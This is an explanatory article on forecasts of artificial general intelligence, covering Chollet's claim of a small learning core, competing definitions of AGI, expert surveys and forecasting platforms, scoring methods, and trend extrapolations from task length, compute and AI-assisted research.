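# Forecasts of near-term artificial general intelligence and the claim that its learning core is small

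## What is being forecast, and what counts as a small learning core

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly any cognitive task a person can. Several prominent researchers expect it around 2030 or sooner. A few of them also think the part of such a system that does the learning will be surprisingly small.

François Chollet wrote the deep learning library Keras and designed the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. In a March 2026 episode of the Y Combinator podcast, he said that AGI would arrive around 2030 and that it might be a codebase of under 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge. This wording comes from an automated summary, Summify's *François Chollet*, though Y Combinator also titled one chapter of the episode "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?"

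Either claim can be true without the other. The size claim is about the shortest program that would work, even if nobody ever writes it, and the date claim is about when the first working system will arrive, however large it is. A short learning algorithm could go undiscovered for a long time, just as people bred animals for thousands of years before anyone published the idea of natural selection, which fits in a paragraph. Or a company could reach AGI in 2028 with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and nobody would know whether a thousandth of them would have been enough.

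Some researchers hold one view without the other. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, wants to strip the knowledge out of language models and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Yet in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away. Chollet gave his own lab's search for a compact learner a 10 to 15% chance of success, so his 2030 forecast for AGI must rest mostly on other approaches.

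### The learning core and the knowledge store

Measuring a learning core requires defining where it ends. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) draws this boundary formally by separating an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. The intelligent system has an internal state, a function that generates a skill program from that state, and a function that updates the state after each situation, response and piece of feedback. A skill program takes in a situation and returns a response. It is a frozen version of what the system can do on one task at one moment. For example, an algorithm that builds and trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill, accounting for how hard the tasks are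 to generalize to.

In these terms, the learning core is the two functions plus whatever the state contains on the first day. The knowledge store is all the facts, skills and reusable routines that accumulate afterwards, whether in weights, files or a database.

In real systems, the line between knowing how to learn and knowing about the world is less clear. Chollet concedes in a footnote that it is subjective, because knowledge itself makes learning easier. The brain's machinery for navigating a flat space, for example, could count as either. Language models blur the line further. Karpathy says that training on internet text gives the network both facts and small circuits that let it learn from its prompt. Both end up in the same weights. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sees no clean separation between language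 and reasoning in these models. If he is right, it may be impossible to extract a learning core from an existing model, though someone might still build one from scratch.

People therefore use "small core" to mean two different things. Chollet's 10,000 lines are source code, which exists before any learning happens, while the other figure, a billion parameters, describes a trained network that has already learned a great deal. Taken literally, the source-code claim has been true for years, because a bare-bones script that defines and trains a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes only a few hundred lines. The claim is interesting only if the code must also learn new things about as efficiently as a person does, from a comparable amount of experience, which no such script can do.

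### Sizes on one scale

To convert lines of code, DNA bases and parameters to bytes, the table assumes 40 one-byte characters per line, 2 bits for each of the genome's roughly 3.1 billion bases (each is one of four letters), and 2 bytes per parameter, a common storage format.

| Object | Size | Multiple of 10,000 lines | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines of code | 0.4 MB | 1 | Compiler, libraries, operating system, training data, knowledge store |
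| Human genome | 775 MB | about 1,900 | The cell that reads it, the womb, a childhood of experience, culture |
| A billion parameters | 2 GB | 5,000 | The code that trains and runs the network, training data, any outside knowledge store |
| A trillion parameters | 2 TB | 5,000,000 | The same code and training data; much of the knowledge store is already inside |

The two "small core" figures, a billion parameters and 10,000 lines of code, differ in size by a factor of 5,000, so a person can easily believe in the first and find the second absurd. The genome falls between them, much nearer to the billion parameters, though how much of it relates to learning is a separate question.

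These sizes in bytes are less firm than they look because they depend on how the information is encoded. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel spoke of "three gigabytes of DNA", which is about the size at one byte per base. At 2 bits per base, the same DNA sequence takes up a quarter of the space. Ordinary file compression would also shrink source code, and might shrink many trained networks.

The code that the counts leave out matters more than the encoding. One line of code can import a library of several hundred thousand lines, so "under 10,000 lines" means little unless we know which libraries are excluded. Chollet's 2019 paper deals with this by fixing one universal computer on which every program runs. The podcast claim, at least in summary, has no rule for what to count.

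Training data is the largest omission. Patel's example is Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 60 TB of text at four characters per token. The weights of its 70-billion-parameter version take up 140 GB, about 0.07 bits per training token. A compact core might need far less training data. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI before the large companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. But that is a separate claim, and a byte count of the core is no evidence for it.

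A machine with a small learning core can still be large. Chollet's version pairs the core with a large knowledge store, and the whole system could fill a data centre. A short program can also take an enormous amount of computing to run.

### What counts as AGI

The date claim is also loose, because forecasters attach their dates to different events. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns output, so a system could meet it after separate, expensive training for each occupation. Because the definition requires only "most" such work, the system could still fail at many tasks. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that economic value depends on wages, regulation and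 what a society chooses to reward. Whether a system counts as AGI could therefore change without any change to the system.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI in terms of learning. Its paper on its newest benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that did every existing job but needed a million examples to learn a new one would meet OpenAI's definition but not this one. This definition fits the small-core claim best because it depends entirely on how well a system learns, whereas a system could meet OpenAI's mostly by drawing on a vast store of knowledge.

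Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He would count a system as AGI if it passed all the typical tasks and teams of people with full access to its workings spent months looking for a weak point and found none. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it. His forecast for AGI is therefore either 2028 or the early 2030s, depending on the definition.

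Definitions don't account for every gap between forecasts. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis said in 2026 that he expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). His definition is close to Legg's full AGI, but his date is some years earlier. Part of the difference may come from the months between the two interviews, but the rest looks like real disagreement about the pace of progress.

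The ARC-AGI tests are often cited in these arguments. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a person needs about 30 seconds per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a version that keeps this format but has fewer tasks that near-trivial methods can solve. Its rules involve several steps or symbols the solver must interpret, and people take about 300 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to explore, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people playing the game for the first time. All the versions avoid language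 and cultural knowledge and assume only what developmental psychologists think humans are born with, such as a sense of objects and simple geometry.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips used to train Astra, announced that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but did not mention this definition in his September post. The AGI Society, a research association, reports in *Evaluating Recent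 Claims of AGI* (2026) that it found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement.

Hardly anyone disputed Astra's abilities. In its best configuration, it scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 and used fewer actions than the typical human player on nearly every level. But in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to call it AGI, arguing that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and the world does not. The foundation had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

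Other verdicts followed from other definitions:

- Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had declared AGI present back in 2023, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do.
- The research firm Forrester had published its criteria in August 2025: software that teaches itself, collaborates and builds tools. It judged that Astra met them, as the title of Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* suggests.
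- The paper *A Definition of AGI* sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. By that standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg. His own trial is weak evidence about Astra, though, since the model he had to supervise for three hours while it moved his playlists was the older GPT-5.6.
- Google DeepMind's new institute asks for all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and Legg, one of its directors, called it premature to say AGI had been achieved, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

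Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. Passing eight would count as strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, since one task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which most well-educated adults could not do.

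Informed people looking at the same system in the same month gave dates for AGI that ranged from 2023 to some point still in the future. Two forecasters who both say "2030" may be predicting different events.

### Reading and scoring a dated forecast

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, "AGI in 2030" is hard to assess without a probability. A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is by a given date, and a full one does so for many dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2045, leaving 25% for later or never. The median date is the end of 2032, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have happened. A headline would probably read "expert expects AGI in 2032", which would leave out both the sizeable chance before 2030 and the long tail of later dates. Summify's account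 of Chollet is also ambiguous, giving his prediction once as "by 2030" and once as "as early as 2030". "By 2030" sounds like he thinks AGI is at least as likely as not by then, while "as early as 2030" could describe the optimistic end of a wide range.

The standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A lower score is better. Here are three invented forecasts for a single year.

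| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model tops a given benchmark | 90% | Happened (1) | 0.01 |
| A large AI company goes bankrupt | 20% | Did not happen (0) | 0.04 |
| A robot passes a set household test | 60% | Did not happen (0) | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, so the score is about 0.14. Someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25. Someone who leaned the same way on each question but with total certainty (100%, 0%, 100%) would get 0.33, the worst of the three, because the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

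Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Three forecasts cannot show this, and even twenty are weak evidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20 events a 70% chance could easily see anywhere from 12 to 16 of them happen. A calibrated forecaster can also be uninformative. If 30% of all the questions come out "yes", someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which ones will. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.21, and a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones will get a better (lower) score.

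An AGI forecast is awkward to score because the event happens at most once, and whether it has happened depends on the definition of AGI. Someone might have said in 2024 that there was a 30% chance of AGI by September 2026. On Forrester's reading, AGI arrived by then, and the forecast's squared error is 0.49. If it did not, as Legg holds, the squared error is 0.09.

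## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Nobody can score an AGI forecast until the event happens or its date passes, so most published dates are based on pooled opinion. Some organisers survey thousands of AI researchers, some question a standing panel, and some run a website where anyone can post a forecast. The year in which AGI, or something like it, reaches a 50% chance ranges from 2030 to 2116 across these results. Much of that range comes from differences in whom the organisers asked and how they worded the question.

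### How a survey produces a date

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked up everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses (15%). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 responses to the first round, from 21% of the researchers on its list.

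A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, but the 85% who didn't respond might think differently. Grace (2025) argues in *FAQ* that any such bias is small. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded less often than average, and those who did respond expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than everyone else, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

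Each respondent gave three estimates. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance that the milestone had happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format). Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three estimates and then averaged the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

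AI Impacts averages probabilities rather than years because a few people who answer "never", which it entered as 100 million years, can dominate an average of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes one question where the median answer for when the probability would reach 50% was 70 years away, while the mean was about 784,000 years. Extreme answers also distort an average of probabilities, but less. If three researchers give 5%, 20% and 95% chances of AGI by 2040, the mean is 40%, twice the middle estimate.

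### Tasks against occupations

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labor", which arrives when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

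In all three published survey rounds, respondents expected the full automation of occupations to come decades after high-level machine intelligence. It should come no later, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

| Survey | Responses | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
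| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates come from different people, so the gap between them doesn't show that any researcher was inconsistent. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some participants got the tasks question (1,714 answers) and others the occupations question (774 answers). Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should have held much the same views, and a gap of this size in every round must come from the questions.

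Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the 69-year gap between the tasks and occupations forecasts. Only people given the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference seems too small to explain the gap, unless many researchers expect a catastrophe. The order of the questions looks more important. Before giving their forecast, people in the occupations group had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a robot surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or imagined employers replacing their staff, despite being told not to.

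Adamczewski found that people have cited the earlier date, 2047, far more widely than the later one. His reanalysis merges the two questions and uses the median respondent instead of the mean. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and merging the questions gives a compromise between two answers without explaining why they differ. Still, the survey supports 2073 about as well as 2047 as a summary of what AI researchers think.

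### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

The second framing effect has nothing to do with what AGI means. It shows up in the raw answers to the tasks question, before any curve-fitting. These are the median responses from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

| Fixed probabilities: years until this chance | Median answer | Fixed years: chance within this time | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
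| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

Researchers asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance typically said 20 years. Those asked instead for the probability at set times typically gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After curve-fitting, the times to a 50% chance are 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The gap is wider for full automation of labor, where the median answer was 70 years in the first format and the median chance within 50 years was only 10% in the second.

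The numbers in the questions may explain some of the gap between the two question formats. Mentioning 40 years makes that sound like a reasonable wait, and asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally, and the 2047 date combines the answers of two groups who had read the same definition.

### Disagreement and drift

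Respondents also disagree widely, which the averages don't show. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of experts gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. When the occupations question asks about 2080 or 2100, the answers form large clusters near zero and near certainty, so almost nobody's answer is close to the average. Few respondents seem to realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked how far their views on timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

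Forecasts also depend on which researchers are surveyed. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of the two more general conferences.

Repeated surveys are better at measuring changes in opinion than at predicting a date, because the question wording distorts each round in much the same way. The forecast date for AI that can do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts recruited respondents from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but those from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest, so the shift in opinion appears real.

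It is less clear whether the researchers had learned something. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that they were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. The 2023 forecast of 2047 fits that pattern, since it was 24 years away. Another round would help settle this. Grace ran one in 2024, but AI Impacts had posted no results from it by May 2026, so the newest published figures in the series are three years old.

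### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys the general public and a group of superforecasters, generalists who earned the label by predicting accurately in forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three waves, panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. By comparison, the AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes.

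Surveying the same people twice shows how many changed their minds, which averages from two separate samples would not. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer that asked people to rate, on a ten-level scale, how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

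LEAP's latest date for AGI comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
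- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Asked when this would happen if it did, experts gave a median answer of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

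It is easy to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but the experts' 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying through by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On that basis the ordinary median falls in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

The event being forecast is also a vote, and a majority of panelists might not agree that AGI has arrived until years after it does. The September argument over GPT-6 Astra showed how far informed people can disagree about a system they have all seen. Questions about votes are also easy to misreport. The institute once asked experts what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe the AI progress that had happened. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress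 by 2030, an error that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a yes-or-no event.

The next two waves covered AI's risks and its benefits, so the 2050 figure predates GPT-6 Astra by about four months.

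### Open platforms

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join, so it has no sample or response rate in the usual sense. Members post a probability distribution and can revise it at any time. The site scores them for accuracy and combines their forecasts into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its main question is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To count, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do very well on a large set of exam questions and programming problems.

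80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the consensus, based on nearly 2,000 responses, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By April, Metaculus showed a median of August 2032.

That is about 25 years before the unconditional LEAP median, and the definitions explain only part of the gap. LEAP's definition is stricter in covering every non-physical profession and limiting cost, but it leaves out robotics, which the model car task requires. Self-selection probably matters too, because people who volunteer to forecast AGI are more likely to think it is near. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also runs a survey open to anyone. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the group's previous survey had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

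Metaculus scores its forecasters, which is an advantage over a survey, though a smaller one here than on most questions. Forecasters build their records on events that resolve within months, and those records may be weak evidence of how well they can predict an event years away. The consensus has also moved a long way. When The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the forecast for an easier question about "weak" AGI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020.

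| Source | Forecasters | Event | 50% date | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | 1,714 AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | October 2023 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | 774 AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 | October 2023 |
| LEAP, experts | Standing panel | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100; otherwise late 2050s | April–May 2026 |
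| Metaculus | About 1,800 volunteers | One system passes four tests | August 2032 | April 2026 |

### What individuals said in the second half of 2026

Several well-known people made forecasts between August and November, and most gave earlier dates than the panel. Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, which Kanchwala reported in August, was narrower than his previous one but had no probability attached. He has also proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system must work out general relativity from only what people knew in 1911. Almost no human could pass it, so his forecast would be very surprising if he meant the test as the threshold, and much less surprising if he meant only broad human-level cognition.

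On 25 November, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI only has to match a typical person, whereas LEAP's system has to beat a top-tenth professional in every desk job, so Legg's forecast and the LEAP experts' forecast of the 2050s could both be right.

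The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so fast in mathematics. He gave no probability for either forecast. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

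Two weeks later Patel's podcast aired a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil was much more cautious. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Of the four, only Erdil and Legg made forecasts that could be evaluated with a Brier score.

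### What pooled opinion leaves out

Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms measure what people believe and how their beliefs change, but they cannot show that the beliefs are right. Averaging many guesses cancels errors only when the errors differ, and AI researchers may make similar errors because they read the same papers and react to the same product launches. Grace and colleagues also point out that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in the past 18 months. The panel's dates may therefore be too late, though a forecaster can be wrong about next year's benchmarks and still be right about AGI.

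None of the questions behind these dates was about how large a learning core has to be. Some of the 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 AI Impacts survey come close to testing efficient learning. One was to beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Another was to write down the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it, which respondents expected AI to be able to do in 12 years. But a system could do either task with a very large network or a very small one.

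Two surveys asked questions that bear on whether AGI needs new algorithms. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the price of computing would have hurt most, and that less progress in algorithms or less effort from researchers would have hurt least. But the question was about past progress, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood it. LEAP's eighth wave asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute left the answers out of its summary.

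The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 survey in which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, without asking for a date. AIMultiple reports that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely. Most respondents therefore seem to think that current approaches lack something. That fits Chollet's view that AGI needs a different kind of learner, but the missing piece could just as well be large as small.

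## Forecasts from trends in capability, compute and research speed

Instead of relying on polls, a forecaster can pick something measurable that has been growing steadily, decide how much of it AGI would need, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. Choosing the level still requires judgement. People have made such forecasts using the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, the computing power behind the models, and the pace of AI research.

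### Task length

The evaluation group METR produces the best-known trend. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to *Against the METR graph*, Transformer's critique of how people use the graph.

The measure comes from Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

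1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form this is P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
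4. The fitted h is the horizon, since a task with t = h has a success probability of one half.

A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% averaged across two-hour tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

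If horizons double every d days, the horizon after t days is h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d), where h₀ is the starting horizon. It reaches a given target after t = d × log₂(target / h₀) days.

The starting horizon, h₀, is that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 12 hours. The target is the "Automated Coder", which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess is that this requires a horizon of one year, down from his earlier guess of three. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 167 times h₀, or 7.4 doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At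 that rate, the horizon would reach one year about 965 days after the release of Opus 4.6, in September 2028.

The same report gives two other doubling times, and the date depends heavily on which one the forecaster uses.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | January 2030 | December 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2028 | April 2029 |
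| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | November 2027 | April 2028 |

Kokotajlo's threshold is for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so all these dates are somewhat early by that threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the starting point, Opus 4.6's horizon, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range alone puts the September 2028 date anywhere from November 2027 to March 2029.

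METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. It considers horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its January suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, the best models of December 2026 should have a horizon of about 60 hours, too long for the suite to measure reliably. The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised the suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the two estimates also used slightly different sets of models.

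An AI system with a horizon of one working year would not be AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

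### Computing power

Older forecasts started from the amount of computation needed to train a model. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the funder Open Philanthropy. Nobody knew how much computation a transformative AI system would take, so she made rough estimates from biology. The lowest was about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs by adulthood, and the highest was about 10⁴¹, for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network of about the brain's capacity. She gave a 10% chance that none of these amounts would be enough.

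Her model then looks for the first year in which

money for one training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ operations required with 2020 methods.

The median came out at around 2050, and Cotra moved her own to about 2040 two years later.

The algorithmic term is the most relevant to a small learning core. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, a four- to eightfold gain over six years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the gain over six years would be about 47,000-fold. The two figures are not quite comparable, because efficiency on benchmarks may not carry over to a system far beyond anything the benchmarks test.

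Current forecasting models usually combine hardware and algorithms into "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows threefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows eighteenfold a year. Forecasters still have to decide how much effective compute AGI needs, but they can now base that estimate on the performance of existing AI models and rely less on comparisons with brains.

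In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anyone who used those estimates would have attributed too much of the progress to hardware rather than algorithms. A forecast that relies mainly on algorithmic progress is also harder to check, because nobody can count the ideas that remain to be found the way a company can count its chips.

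Kaplan's account fits the view that a good learner needs less computation than people thought, but it provides little evidence about the size of the learning core. A training run of just under 10²⁶ operations is enormous, and the resulting model still mixes its learning core with its stored knowledge.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The models above treat progress as something that happens at a given rate. The AI Futures Project's model lets the rate change, because AI systems increasingly do the research that improves AI systems. In outline, it works like this:

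1. Estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.
2. Project effective compute forward from spending, hardware and research effort.
3. At each step, work out how much the AI of that date speeds up research, and add this to the research effort.
4. Repeat until AI can do all the coding, and then all the research.

The first step originally used METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this had serious weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and the answer can change the forecast date a lot.

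The group now prefers "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and estimates how long the result takes to double. For example, if AI makes engineers three times as fast, the excess is 2. If the excess doubles every six months, a year later it is 8 and engineers are nine times as fast. The forecaster extends the trend until it reaches the uplift expected of an Automated Coder. Uplift is closer to what is being forecast than performance on a set of test tasks, but it is hard to measure, and engineers may misjudge their own.

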